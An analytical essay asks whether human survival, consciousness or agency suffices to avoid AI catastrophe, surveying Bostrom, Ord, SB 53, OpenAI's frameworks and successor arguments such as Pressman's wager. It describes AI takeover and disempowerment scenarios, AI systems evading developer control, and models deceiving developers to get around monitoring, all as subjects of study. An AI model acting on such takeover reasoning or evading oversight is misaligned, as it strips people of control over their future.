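# Whether preserving human consciousness and agency is enough to avoid a civilisational catastrophe from AI

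## The question, the conditions and six test cases

Research on the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) covers several kinds of disaster. An AI system might pursue goals its developers never intended and prove impossible to stop. People might use AI to build weapons or seize power. Or people might hand over one decision after another to AI, each time for a sensible reason, until humans have little say in anything important. Researchers disagree about how likely each of these is and, less openly, about which would be catastrophes for civilisation as a whole.

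Many writers on AI catastrophe never quite state what they think avoiding one requires. Some write as if humanity has escaped the worst so long as people are alive. Others look to consciousness, meaning that there are beings who have experiences, whether those beings are humans or machines that have replaced them. Others look to agency, the capacity to form one's own aims and act on them effectively, or to whether anything has become impossible to change. The question here is whether any of these is enough, and in particular whether civilisation has avoided catastrophe if people keep both consciousness and agency, whatever else is lost.

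The answer affects what people should try to protect. If lasting human agency guarantees that no catastrophe has occurred, a government could focus on keeping AI under human control and leave everything else to ordinary politics. If it doesn't, a society could keep AI fully under human control and still suffer a catastrophe.

### How Bostrom and Ord define existential catastrophe

The standard definitions come from two philosophers, Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord. Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002) sorts risks by how many people they affect and how badly. An endurable risk leaves its victims able to recover or cope. A terminal risk kills them, or permanently cripples them so badly that they lose most of their potential to live as they would wish. A recession is local and endurable, and a genocide is local and terminal. An existential risk is global and terminal, with an outcome that would "either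 annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential".

The second half of that sentence is broad. Bostrom named four kinds of existential disaster, and only the first, the "bang", has to involve extinction. In a "crunch", human life goes on but never develops into posthumanity, his word for a form of life with far greater capacities. One example he gives is Aldous Huxley's novel *Brave New World*, whose citizens are alive and mostly comfortable. In a "shriek", posthumanity arrives but realises only a narrow range of what was possible and desirable, perhaps because a few people controlled the first superintelligent machine and built the future around their own tastes. In a "whimper", an advanced civilisation slowly and permanently loses the things people value.

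The definition excludes disasters from which humanity could eventually recover. A Nazi-style Reich that ruled for a decade would therefore be endurable in Bostrom's sense, though he says this makes it no less horrible.

Eleven years later Bostrom (2013), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, revised both the definition and the list. The potential at stake became potential "for desirable future development", and the four kinds became these:

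- human extinction, before humanity reaches technological maturity (roughly, the greatest productivity and control over nature that anyone could feasibly achieve);
- permanent stagnation, where humanity survives but never reaches that maturity;
- flawed realisation, where humanity reaches it in a way that yields only a small part of the possible value and that nobody can put right;
- subsequent ruination, where humanity reaches it in good order and then ruins its prospects for good.

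In his 2013 paper, Bostrom uses "humanity" to mean Earth-originating intelligent life, whatever its species. He therefore classes a world in which unconscious machines replace biological minds as flawed realisation, not extinction, and humanity in his sense can survive even if there are no humans and nobody experiences anything. He also counts every premature extinction as an existential catastrophe, even one that would be fairly benign on some theories of value, because his definition doesn't require an outcome to be bad all things considered. So the label "existential catastrophe" doesn't by itself settle whether an outcome is a catastrophe in the ordinary sense. As he acknowledges, applying the label to the last two classes itself requires a value judgement.

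In *The Precipice*, Ord (2020) shortened the definition of an existential catastrophe to the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. Extinction is only "the most obvious way" for that to happen. In a 2020 interview about the book on the Future of Life Institute's podcast, he described potential as the set of all the futures that humanity could still bring about, and measured it by the value of the best ones realistically within reach. Extinction shrinks the set to a single future in which humans make no more choices. An unrecoverable collapse of civilisation leaves a few meagre options. The third possibility is a dystopia with no way out, which Ord describes in the book as "a world with civilization intact, but locked into a terrible form". An existential catastrophe need not hurt anyone alive at the time. In the interview, Ord imagined everyone painlessly disappearing at the end of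 a natural life, which would still cut off the future.

A survey of these definitions, written for the research group Convergence Analysis, collects Ord's passages on how much potential must be lost. The loss need not be total, but most of the potential must be gone and very little must remain. If humanity could do vastly better than it does today, freezing the world in its present state for ever would count as such a loss. Ord compares this to parents who decide not to educate their child. Nobody suffers at first, and the harm lies in what the child can never become. He also allows for a "desired dystopia", which most of its inhabitants want. His examples include a world that forever fails to recognise some grave injustice and a world whose people deliberately replace themselves with machines that cannot feel.

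Which worlds belong in this category depends on one's moral theory. The EA Forum's encyclopedia entry on dystopia says that a world that permanently gave everyone the life of the most privileged people in today's richest countries might be a dystopia to a classical utilitarian, because worlds designed for positive experience could contain much more value.

None of these definitions equates existential catastrophe with extinction, although the Convergence Analysis survey complains that people often say "existential risk" when they mean only the risk of extinction. The definitions are still open to argument, and Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, finds it "not completely clear" what the notion amounts to. This report's working definition of an existential catastrophe is human extinction or another permanent and drastic loss of what humanity could have achieved.

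That is narrower than what most people mean by a catastrophe. Ord deliberately excludes new dark ages from which humanity would recover. The book chapter *Endgame Philosophy* criticises Bostrom for setting the bar "incredibly and unnecessarily high" by relegating mass suffering on a planetary scale to a lesser category. Bostrom's category may suit his purposes, but this report uses a wider one. Here, "civilisational catastrophe" means a loss on the scale of a whole civilisation, whether or not it is permanent and whether or not people die. A condition that rules out only existential catastrophes therefore does not answer the report's question.

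### Four conditions, two of them ambiguous

Authors easily conflate four conditions because they have mostly occurred together so far: people are alive, people are conscious, people have agency, and nothing is locked in. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) separates some of them by treating survival, civilisational capacity and agency as distinct dimensions, so that a large and healthy population could still be permanently powerless.

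The first condition is the plainest. It holds if members of *Homo sapiens* continue to exist in more than token numbers.

"Consciousness is preserved" can mean that human beings go on having experiences, or that some conscious beings exist, human or not. The first reading requires little more than human survival, because living people are normally conscious. If conscious machines or other conscious non-human minds replaced humanity entirely, the condition would fail on the first reading but hold on the second. Someone who says that AI must not extinguish "the light of consciousness" may have either reading in mind.

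Agency can be individual or collective. Individual agency concerns a person's own life, such as whom to marry, where to live and how to spend the day. Collective agency concerns the direction of society, such as which laws it has, which technologies it builds, and who holds power and on what terms. A person can have a good deal of individual agency and no collective agency, as many people in mild autocracies do. Disempowerment, the loss of effective human influence over how the world is run, is a loss of collective agency, and people might live through it in comfort. Collective agency, as meant here, also has to belong to people in general. If ten owners of an AI company directed the world, humanity would not have kept its collective agency, even though some humans would still be in charge.

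Lock-in is a state in which values, institutions or a distribution of power can no longer change in practice. The absence of lock-in overlaps with collective agency, but a society can be free of lock-in and still lack collective agency. For example, competition between AI systems might change institutions every year while humans only watched. Nothing would be locked in, because humans could still win back control, but until they did, they would have no collective agency.

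### What it takes for a condition to be sufficient

A condition is sufficient for a result if the result holds wherever the condition does. *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, says that in the standard treatment "if p, then q" is false only when p is true and q is false. Here p is "people have kept their agency" and q is "there has been no catastrophe", so one case in which people have kept their agency and a catastrophe has still happened would refute the claim that agency is sufficient. The case can be unlikely, because a sufficient condition has to guarantee the result in every future where the condition holds.

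A defender of the condition can honestly reply to such a case either that the people in it have not really kept their agency or that what happened to them, however regrettable, is not a catastrophe. Most of the disagreements between the views depend on one of these replies. The first reply becomes dishonest if the defender widens the meaning of "agency" with each counterexample until it covers everything that could make a future good. The condition is then sufficient only because it leaves nothing out, and it no longer helps anyone decide what to protect.

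A condition can fail this test and still be very useful. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry discusses the sentence "If Lambert was present, it was a good seminar." Lambert might always speak brilliantly, so that his presence makes any seminar good. Or he might sit in silence but almost always know which seminars will be worth attending. His presence is then an excellent reason to expect a good seminar, although it does not make the seminar good and he will occasionally be wrong.

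Human survival or human agency might be like Lambert in the second story. If most of the ways AI could ruin the future also involve killing people, then finding people alive is strong evidence that the future is not ruined, and anyone can check it. A commenter in an online discussion of *Existential Risk and Existential Hope*, a paper on definitions, defended extinction as a yardstick, writing that it "misses a bunch of bad fail-scenarios, but is at least concrete". Bostrom advises maximising the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome without an existential catastrophe, but he calls this a rule of thumb at best, since there are other moral ends. So a counterexample to sufficiency shows that a condition gives no guarantee, but how often the condition would mislead someone who relied on it depends on how probable the counterexamples are.

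### Six cases

The following cases are invented to distinguish the conditions, though several closely resemble cases in the work of Bostrom and Ord. In the first two, humans had fewer and fewer children, nobody killed them, and the last of them died of old age.

1. Unconscious machines. Humans are gone. Machines run factories, do science, settle disputes among themselves and talk about their hopes and worries. None of them has any experiences, and no conscious being will ever exist again. This could come about, the EA Forum entry suggests, if computers cannot be conscious at all, or if competition favours designs that do the same work more cheaply without consciousness.

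2. Conscious successors. From the outside this world looks exactly like the first. The difference is that the machines are digital minds, computer-based beings with experiences of their own, and their lives go very well.

3. Comfort without influence. Humans are healthy and, when anyone asks, content. They choose their friends, homes and pastimes. AI systems decide how the world is run, and no vote, protest or plan by humans can alter that, now or later.

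4. Shaped wants. Elections are fair and courts work. Humans own most of the wealth and can overrule any machine. But for decades AI tutors, assistants and news services have shaped what people want, and people cannot tell which of their wishes came about in this way. They feel entirely free.

5. The uncorrected error. People are free, rich and in charge. Their economy rests on a grave wrong: they create enormous numbers of digital minds that suffer, and they believe that these minds feel nothing. Nothing stops them from finding out and changing course. They never do.

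6. The lost point. People are free, rich and in charge, nothing is locked in, and they treat each other and every other kind of being decently. AI systems do all work better than humans can, from surgery to songwriting. Anyone may still learn a craft or keep up a tradition, but nothing depends on it, and human work, skills and traditions have lost their point for the people who used to live by them.

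The table shows which conditions each case meets, with agency meaning human agency throughout.

| Case | People are alive | Humans are conscious | Some beings are conscious | Individual agency | Collective agency | Nothing is locked in |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Unconscious machines | No | No | No | No | No | No |
| 2. Conscious successors | No | No | Yes | No | No | No |
| 3. Comfort without influence | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
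| 4. Shaped wants | Yes | Yes | Yes | In form | In form | In form |
| 5. The uncorrected error | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 6. The lost point | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Cases 1 and 2 count as locked in because power has passed for good to beings who are not human, even if those beings go on revising their own institutions. Ord similarly describes extinction as getting locked into a world without humans. Someone who counts the successors in case 2 as part of humanity, as Bostrom's definition allows, would fill in that row differently, perhaps with "yes" all the way across. Finneron-Burns observes in *‘Humanity’* that people who discuss the extinction of humanity show no clear agreement about what "humanity" means.

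Case 1 meets none of the conditions in the table, so it cannot refute any of them. It is included for comparison with case 2, and because it meets a condition outside the table, that intelligent life of some kind continues.

"In form" in case 4 means that all the outward procedures of choice are present and working. The dispute is over whether people who choose in this way have agency, which includes forming their own aims. The same doubt applies to the last column, because a society can use its power to change course only if its members come to want a change.

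The people in case 5 never correct their error, but they are not locked in, because they could. Ord's desired dystopia, by contrast, has no way out. Case 6 is even further from Ord's and Bostrom's definitions, which both require a permanent loss, because the people in it remain free to reorganise their society so that human work matters again. If their situation is a catastrophe at all, it is a civilisational one.

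## The view that human survival is enough

Hardly anyone argues at length that a civilisation has escaped catastrophe as long as its people are alive; the view is mostly a working assumption. Legislators, companies and forecasters need a test for catastrophe that they can apply, and they usually choose the number of deaths, often alongside the amount of financial damage.

The continued existence of human beings in more than token numbers is too weak a condition for avoiding catastrophe. A pandemic that killed four billion people would leave about half of humanity alive, but it would still be a catastrophe for civilisation. The stricter version worth testing is that there has been no catastrophe if humanity survives and AI has not killed people on a massive scale.

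### Deaths and damage in laws and company rules

California's SB 53, which the state enacted in September 2025, obliges large developers of the most powerful AI models to publish how they manage "catastrophic risk". The text of the law, as AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces it in an online archive of AI legislation, defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will play a material part in "the death of, or serious injury to, more than 50 people", or in property damage or loss of more than $1 billion. The harm must come from a single incident, in which the model does one of three things:

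- it gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- without meaningful human oversight, it carries out a cyberattack, or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it;
- it evades the control of its developer or user.

SB 53's definition therefore includes loss of control only as one way people might die or lose property. An AI system that escaped its developer's control and gradually took over the administration of a country would fall outside the definition if it hurt few people and caused little property loss. So would harm that built up over years without resulting from a single incident. The definition also excludes risks from lawful activity of the federal government.

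New York has adopted the same test. The amended text of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* repeats California's thresholds almost word for word, and a commentary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, confirms that the two definitions are the same. The governor signed the amendment in March 2026, according to another firm's briefing, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, but the law does not take effect until 1 January 2027.

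OpenAI sets a much higher bar for itself. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers "severe harm", defined as "the death or grave injury of thousands of people", or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. A 2023 draft, *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, used a similar test but explicitly included existential risk, which the 2025 definition does not mention.

OpenAI puts a severe danger on its list of tracked risks only if it can describe a plausible path to the harm and measure the capability behind it, and if the harm is one that existing tools could not already cause and would either strike at once or be impossible to remedy. OpenAI decided that persuasion by AI does not meet these criteria, and deals with it through usage rules and monitoring instead. The framework therefore does not cover the kind of influence at work in case 4, where AI has shaped what people want. In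 *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, Constantin (2026) reported in August that the company was revising the framework. OpenAI was still applying it on 1 September, when it judged in *Path to Astra* that its Astra model had reached the framework's critical level for cyberattack capability.

The best-known public warning is narrower still. In May 2023 hundreds of researchers and executives, including the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit. They declared that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war, which people also tend to measure in deaths.

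The European Union's AI Act goes further, defining systemic risk broadly enough to include harm to fundamental rights and to society as a whole. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which developers can follow to show that they comply with the Act, names four such risks: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to meet both the code and SB 53, includes campaigns to "undermine democratic processes" in its description of harmful manipulation. It describes loss of control as the inability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model, and also includes conduct that would be murder or theft if a person did it. Neither description requires that anyone die.

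Acting on the wider list is harder. OpenAI has defined tiers of danger for cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control, each with examples of what a model at that tier could do. It has no such tiers for harmful manipulation. It calls its approach to that risk exploratory and expects to rely mainly on monitoring after release.

### What forecasters count

A forecasting question must define its event precisely so that people can later judge whether it happened. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which subject experts and people with outstanding forecasting records estimated the chances of various disasters. The organisers defined a catastrophe as an event that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years, and extinction as a fall in the world's population below 5,000.

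A tenth of today's population is more than 800 million people. That is 16 million times the number in the California and New York laws, although the laws and the tournament are both about "catastrophe". Both count deaths, so a world with no deaths from AI scores zero on either measure, whatever else has happened in it.

AI Impacts, a research group that surveys AI researchers about the future of their field, asks more broadly for the probability that AI will cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". This wording allows for the possibility that an outcome could be as bad as extinction even if people survive. But each respondent gives one number for both outcomes, so someone who expects a comfortable, powerless future and someone who expects everybody to die can give the same answer. Anyone who quotes the result as the chance that AI will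 kill everyone leaves out disempowerment.

### Survival stories

Philosophers have also framed the subject as whether humanity survives or is destroyed. *AI Survival Stories*, by Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, begins with an argument from two premises, that AI systems will become extremely powerful and that, if they do, they will destroy humanity. Humanity survives if either premise is false, and the paper describes four ways this could happen. Scientific barriers might keep AI from becoming powerful enough. Humanity might ban the research. Powerful AI systems might have goals that keep them from destroying humanity, which is the paper's sense of "alignment". Or people might reliably detect and disable any system that had the goal of destroying them.

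They find a difficulty with each story. A lot of talent and money is going into AI, so a scientific barrier looks doubtful. A ban would need the whole world to agree, but every country and company would have a reason to keep racing. People and AI systems may come into conflict over resources and people's plans to control the AI. Safeguards have to become more reliable as the systems become more powerful.

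Cappelen and colleagues treat the four stories as layers of protection, any one of which is enough for humanity to survive. To estimate the probability of doom, they ask how likely each layer is to hold if the previous ones have failed. If, for illustration, each layer has an even chance of holding, the probability that all four fail is 1/2 × 1/2 × 1/2 × 1/2, or one in sixteen, and the other fifteen sixteenths count as survival.

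What those fifteen sixteenths contain depends on the meaning of "survive". The paper distinguishes four outcomes:

- extinction;
- near-extinction, in which the human population is drastically reduced over thousands of years;
- loss of autonomy, in which people can no longer make meaningful choices or control their own destiny;
- loss of control, in which AI systems hold political power but may leave people a good deal of freedom in their personal lives.

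In the paper's sense, humanity fails to survive if any of the first three happens, but not if it merely loses control. Case 3, where people run their own lives but not the world, is very nearly mere loss of control, so humanity "survives" in it. Case 3 is also not a catastrophe in the paper's terms, because a catastrophe requires AI to destroy millions of people. The line between surviving and not surviving is a little blurred, because the people in case 3 make meaningful choices about their own lives but don't control the destiny of their species.

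Cappelen and colleagues present this as a choice of terms and invite readers to substitute their own. They do not say that case 3 would be acceptable. But the choice of terms could affect what people do. Cappelen and colleagues suggest that if survival depends on alignment, people should try to create conditions under which AI systems are happy to coexist with them. Those conditions might include leaving the AI systems in charge, which would be acceptable to someone who wanted only human survival but not to someone who wanted people to keep governing themselves.

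### Why counting deaths is a reasonable test

The first argument for the view is that deaths can be counted. A court or an inspector can establish whether 50 people died in an incident and, with more difficulty, whether an AI model contributed to it. Nobody has a comparable unit for lost influence or a narrowed culture. If a law required companies to prevent "the loss of what makes civilisation valuable", they would not know what they had to do, and a company accused of breaking it could always say that it understood value differently.

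People also broadly agree that deaths on this scale would be bad. The philosopher Émile Torres, who writes on the ethics of human extinction, describes a "consensus view" that extinction would be bad at least insofar as it made people suffer or cut their lives short against their will. Even most of those who think it would be better if humanity no longer existed accept this, and many of them rule out using violence to bring that about. There is no such consensus about the wider classes of existential disaster, and Bostrom concedes that nobody can apply those classes without making a value judgement. A government that tried to prevent a "flawed" future would first have to decide what a good one looks like, and citizens of a free country have reason to be wary of a government making that decision.

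Probably the most powerful argument for this view is that extinction is irreversible, while most other losses leave people who can do something about them. Europe recovered from the Black Death, Germany and Japan rebuilt after 1945, and many dictatorships have given way to elected governments. People must be alive to put right whatever else goes wrong, so it makes sense to protect their lives first.

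All of this is good reason to put survival first, but it gives much less support to the view that survival is enough. Even if survivors can repair most other losses, there may be some they cannot.

### What extinction takes away besides lives

Whether survival is enough also depends on why extinction is bad. Torres distinguishes the process of going extinct, in which people die or stop having children, from the state of being extinct, in which no people are left. Answers differ on whether that state is bad in addition to whatever people suffered on the way to it.

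On what Torres calls an equivalence view, extinction is bad only to the extent that the process causes suffering or early death. If everybody freely decided to have no children, and the last people died old and contented, nothing bad would have happened. Jan Narveson, a utilitarian who took this view, concluded that people have no duty to keep the species going. An extinction in which AI killed everyone would still be the worst catastrophe possible, because no other could have as many victims. It might also hurt each victim more than an ordinary disaster would, since people who knew that everything was ending could not take comfort in others living on. Torres broadly holds an equivalence view and considers this prospect horrific.

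On a further-loss view, the absence of people is itself a loss. Derek Parfit made the point by comparing peace, a disaster that kills 99 per cent of humanity and a disaster that kills everyone. He thought the gap between the two disasters was far greater than the gap between peace and the first disaster. Torres pictures the dispute as a graph on which badness rises with the number of deaths. When the last person dies, the line levels off for an equivalence theorist and jumps for a further-loss theorist. Henry Sidgwick, who held a further-loss view, thought it would be the greatest crime imaginable if everyone refused to have children, even though this need not hurt anybody.

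Further-loss theorists disagree about what the further loss is. Many utilitarians think it is the happiness of people who will now never live. The astronomer Carl Sagan calculated that 500 trillion people could still be born if humanity lasted another ten million years with a steady population and hundred-year lives. Samuel Scheffler points to things people value that depend on human activity, such as singing, friendship, family celebrations and jokes. Others mention unfinished projects such as world peace or a complete science. Günther Anders thought that the dead would die a second time when nobody was left to remember them, and Hans Jonas feared the disappearance of the only known beings who can take moral responsibility for what they do. Further-loss theorists also disagree about whether conscious successors could make up for any of this.

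Neither kind of view supports the claim that survival is enough. If suffering and early death are all that matter, it makes no difference whether the victims belong to the last generation. A world of billions of tormented survivors could then be far worse than a gentle extinction. If the further losses matter too, most of them can happen while people are alive. A regime can end free science, forbid songs and jokes, and keep every future generation miserable.

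Two of the losses on the list differ from the others because, as long as there are people, somebody can remember the dead and there are beings capable of taking moral responsibility. A philosopher who thought that these outweighed everything else would have the best theoretical reason to treat survival as sufficient. But people cannot take responsibility for anything without some freedom, or remember the past without some access to the truth about it, and a regime could deny them both.

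### Case 3 and a permanent tyranny

A permanent tyranny is the clearest test of this view. Suppose a small group uses AI to take over the world without bloodshed, and machines replace police and soldiers. The rulers decide what people may believe and whom they may marry, and imprison those who object. They feed everyone, and they kill almost nobody because they have no need to. Their rule never ends. The table applies the tests described above to this world and to case 3.

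| Test | What counts | Case 3 | Permanent tyranny with few deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 and RAISE Act | More than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or over $1 billion of property loss, in one incident | No | No |
| OpenAI, *Preparedness Framework* | Thousands dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage | No | No |
| 2023 statement | Extinction | No | No |
| Persuasion Tournament | Over a tenth of humanity dead within five years | No | No |
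| Cappelen and colleagues | Extinction, near-extinction or loss of autonomy | Probably not | Yes |
| AI Impacts | Extinction, or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | Yes | Unclear, as some humans hold power |
| EU code of practice | Includes loss of control and harmful manipulation | Perhaps | Perhaps |

Under tests that depend on deaths or damage, neither world is a catastrophe. That result is very hard to defend for the tyranny. It is one of Ord's inescapable dystopias, and most people who do not follow Ord would still call it a catastrophe.

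A defender of survival can answer that tyrannies end, so the survivors will eventually put things right. Past tyrannies ended when dictators died and their heirs quarrelled, when soldiers refused to fire on crowds, or when foreign armies invaded. But a worldwide regime has no foreign enemies, machine soldiers need not refuse orders, and a ruler could leave enforcement to AI systems that don't grow old. Such a regime may well be unlikely, but if survival is enough to avoid catastrophe, it has to be enough in unlikely cases too. Even if the tyranny fell after three centuries, and so was not an existential catastrophe, twelve generations would have lived and died under it, which is surely a loss on the scale of a civilisation.

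Case 3 is less clear. Its people are healthy, say they are content, and still have the singing, the friendships and the jokes. The defender can add that most people in history had little say in their government, yet few would call all of history a catastrophe. Someone who thinks that only the quality of people's experiences matters may see nothing wrong with case 3.

Even this person should worry that the people in case 3 are safe only because the AI systems treat them well. If that changed, the people could do nothing about it. The best argument for the view was that survivors can usually repair what has gone wrong, but the people in case 3 have lost the power to repair anything important. That makes their survival less secure, though it doesn't prove that a catastrophe has already happened.

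The other way to rescue the view is to say that people under a permanent tyranny have not really survived. Cappelen and colleagues do something like this when they count loss of autonomy as a failure to survive, and the question AI Impacts asks has a similar effect. These broader definitions better describe what people fear, but "survival" now includes a judgement about which choices are meaningful or how severe a loss of power is. It therefore loses the two practical advantages that made it attractive as a test, because it can no longer be determined by counting survivors, and people who agree about mass death will disagree about it.

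### Thresholds as triggers

The people who write thresholds have a good reply to most of this criticism, because a threshold sets the point at which a duty begins. Setting one does not imply that everything below it is fine, just as a speed limit does not imply that driving just under it is safe in fog.

The texts support this reading. SB 53 requires developers to report "critical safety incidents" within 15 days, and some of these fall far short of the catastrophic threshold. A loss of control over a model qualifies if it injures one person. Even if nobody is hurt, an incident also qualifies if a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The RAISE Act lists the same incidents but requires reports within 72 hours. Its duties apply in addition to those in other laws and leave existing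 rights and remedies intact. OpenAI says it handles many lesser harms elsewhere and set a high threshold so that the worst risks get attention in proportion to their size.

The reply is right about the claims in these documents. It also means that the documents don't support the view that survival is enough, because none of them contains that claim.

They can still encourage people to act as if it were true. Under SB 53, a large developer's published framework and its regular reports to the state on the internal use of its models deal with catastrophic risk as the law defines it. The law, as enacted, requires a yearly review of the definitions that determine which models and developers it covers, but not of the definition of "catastrophic risk". A company can therefore comply fully every year without having to ask whether its models are leaving people with less say over how their society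 is run.

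## The view that continued conscious life is enough

Some writers think humanity matters because its members have experiences and care about things. Since they think other beings could do that too, they consider human survival the wrong thing to look for. In its simplest form, the view holds that civilisation has avoided catastrophe as long as conscious life continues, whether in humans or in machines that have replaced them. Much of the view's appeal comes from how bleak a future without conscious life looks.

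### A world with nobody in it

Bostrom (2004), in *The Future of Human Evolution*, described how ordinary competition could produce a technologically advanced world in which nobody experiences anything. He supposed that people learn to scan a brain in enough detail to run it as a program, and that these "uploads" copy themselves and compete for work. An upload that needs arithmetic can buy it from a specialised module instead of doing it itself, and it can go on to buy language, and eventually decisions about its own life. Uploads that prefer to do these things themselves are less efficient, so over time the others drive them out. What remains may be a network of modules that is more intelligent than anything alive today but contains no conscious being.

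The uploads could not easily refuse to take part. They could copy themselves almost instantly, so unless somebody limited copying, their numbers would grow faster than the economy and push average income down towards subsistence, leaving little to spend on inefficient hobbies. Bostrom uses this scenario, which he does not predict, to undermine the assumption that evolution, having produced consciousness once, will keep favouring it.

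He calls the result "an uninhabited society", and in 2014 he compared it to a Disneyland with no children. It has enormous wealth and nobody to benefit from it. He says the disaster is that none of the machines is conscious, not that they have replaced biological humans, since whether a mind runs on neurons or on silicon seems to make no fundamental moral difference.

Bostrom does not treat machine consciousness as enough to avoid disaster. He describes a second scenario, a "radically impoverished" world in which the workers are conscious but competition has left them only drab, repetitive labour, with no humour, love, art or play.

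Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that superintelligent AI would kill everyone and probably leave a world without conscious life. In *Effectiveness, Consciousness, and AI Welfare*, they point out that the chess computer Deep Blue beat the best human players without feeling anything. They also cite AIXI, a one-line formula for an ideal reasoner in which no step involves experience. AIXI would need infinite computing power, so it shows only that planning has no obvious need for consciousness. Experience may well be useful in human thinking, but other designs could do the same work differently, much as fireflies and anglerfish produce light through different chemistry.

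An AI might also be conscious without valuing consciousness. Yudkowsky and Soares argue in *Losing the Future* that an AI that started out conscious might remove its own experiences when they got in the way of its goals, and that one that started out unconscious would have no reason to become conscious. They put the chance that a superintelligence would care about consciousness at "significantly less than" 50 per cent, and the chance that it would care about happy experiences lower still. They describe these estimates as guesses and acknowledge that training AI to predict humans might give it something like human feelings.

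VanRullen (2025), in *AI Consciousness and Existential Risk*, also treats intelligence and consciousness as separate dimensions, but he considers the possibility that the algorithms that produce consciousness are necessary for any sufficiently advanced intelligence. If so, Case 1, the world of unconscious machines, would be impossible. Any superintelligent successors would be conscious, though they could still be miserable or cruel.

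### What the advocates ask for

The roboticist Hans Moravec called intelligent machines humanity's "mind children" and thought people had no reason to resent being replaced by them. He argued that competition would push all minds, human or machine, towards whatever form worked best, so the human form would not last long anyway. But Bostrom fears that this same process might eliminate consciousness. Moravec's argument that people will have successors gives very little reason to expect good ones. Machines would also have to inherit something from humanity to count as its children.

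The astrophysicist Martin Rees, a former president of the Royal Society, comes closest to the simple view that continued conscious life is enough, at least in the title of his interview on the podcast The Trajectory, *If They're Conscious, We Should Step Aside*. According to the podcast's summary, Rees sees humanity as a stepping stone to artificial minds that design their own successors. On this view, the true tragedy would be to squander the chance of a "vastly more diverse and potent future", not to lose the human species. This standard requires more than consciousness, the only condition in the title, because a conscious future could be monotonous and feeble.

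The interview belongs to a series on the "worthy successor", an idea promoted by Dan Faggella, the founder of a company that researches AI. TechTarget's *A vision of an AI future that might not include humans* begins its description of such a successor with greater capability and intelligence. To be worthy, the successor must also be good enough to deserve to steer the future, and guests on the series give different answers about what would make it deserving. In an episode that The Trajectory summarises, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith imagines a civilisation growing wiser, with AI tools helping people think more clearly. A worthy successor of that kind might still consist largely of humans.

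John David Pressman, who writes about AI and the future, gives the most detailed version of this view. He would value successors who resembled humans in temperament, had learned from human culture and went on learning. He adopts Yudkowsky's standard that the future should contain conscious beings who care about each other and have fun, and estimates how likely AI successors are to meet several parts of it. He gives an 80 per cent chance each that they will be conscious and that they won't simply tamper with their own reward signals. He gives a 90 per cent chance each that there will be more than one of them to care about, that they will get bored in roughly the right way, and that they will continue to learn actively.

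Pressman does not multiply these figures. On his estimates, the chance of all five would be about 47 per cent if they were independent. It is probably higher, because a mind that resembles a human one in some respects is more likely to do so in others. But he clearly does not treat the 80 per cent chance of consciousness as the chance of a good future.

### Pressman's wager

Pressman applies his view of successors to the question of whether to pause AI development. He imagines two buttons. The first represents a 30-year pause, with a 15 per cent chance of a nuclear war that kills about 95 per cent of people. The survivors of that war could never rebuild an industrial economy, because the easily reached fossil fuels would be gone. The second represents building advanced AI now, with a 10 per cent chance that a new species of AI kills everyone. That species would then spread through the universe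 and create a future worth 70 per cent as much as the one humans would have created. Pressman would press the second button.

Suppose the future that humans would otherwise have is worth 100. Pausing has an expected loss of 0.15 × 100, or 15, and building has an expected loss of 0.10 × (100 − 70), or 3. On these assumptions, the expected loss from pausing is five times as large. The figure for pausing uses the full 100 because Pressman counts the survivors' pre-industrial future as almost worthless by comparison. If 580 million people lived at any one time for another million years, there would be 5.8 × 10^14 years of human life. He compares this with Bostrom's lower estimate for a humanity that settles the universe, which is 10^34 years.

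The conclusion doesn't depend heavily on the figure of 70 per cent. The table gives the expected losses for other values. The last column allows for recovery, and gives the chance of full recovery at which pausing and building would have equal expected losses.

| Value of the successors' future | Expected loss from building | Expected loss from pausing, no recovery | Chance of recovery that makes them equal |
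|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | 3 | 15 | 80% |
| 35 | 6.5 | 15 | 57% |
| 0 | 10 | 15 | 33% |
| −50 | 15 | 15 | 0% |

Even if the successors' future is worth nothing, the loss is 10 from building and 15 from pausing. Pausing becomes the better choice only if their future is considerably worse than nothing, which it could be if it contained vast suffering. Pressman says he would press the first button if the second produced a machine that filled the universe with something pointless, such as paperclips. His numbers do not support that choice, so he must be giving weight to something not included in them.

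The result depends on 15 being more than 10 and on the survivors never recovering. If they instead had an even chance of rebuilding, the loss from pausing would be 7.5, which makes pausing worse than building if the successors are worth 70 and better if they are worth nothing. The quality of the successors decides the matter only if the assumptions change in some such way.

Pressman also assumes that building AI carries no risk of nuclear war. If a race to build it carried the same 15 per cent risk, the expected loss from building would be 15 plus 3 per cent of the remaining 85, or about 17.6, and pausing would be the better choice. On the other hand, the wager leaves out any danger from AI after the pause ends, which makes pausing look safer than it may be.

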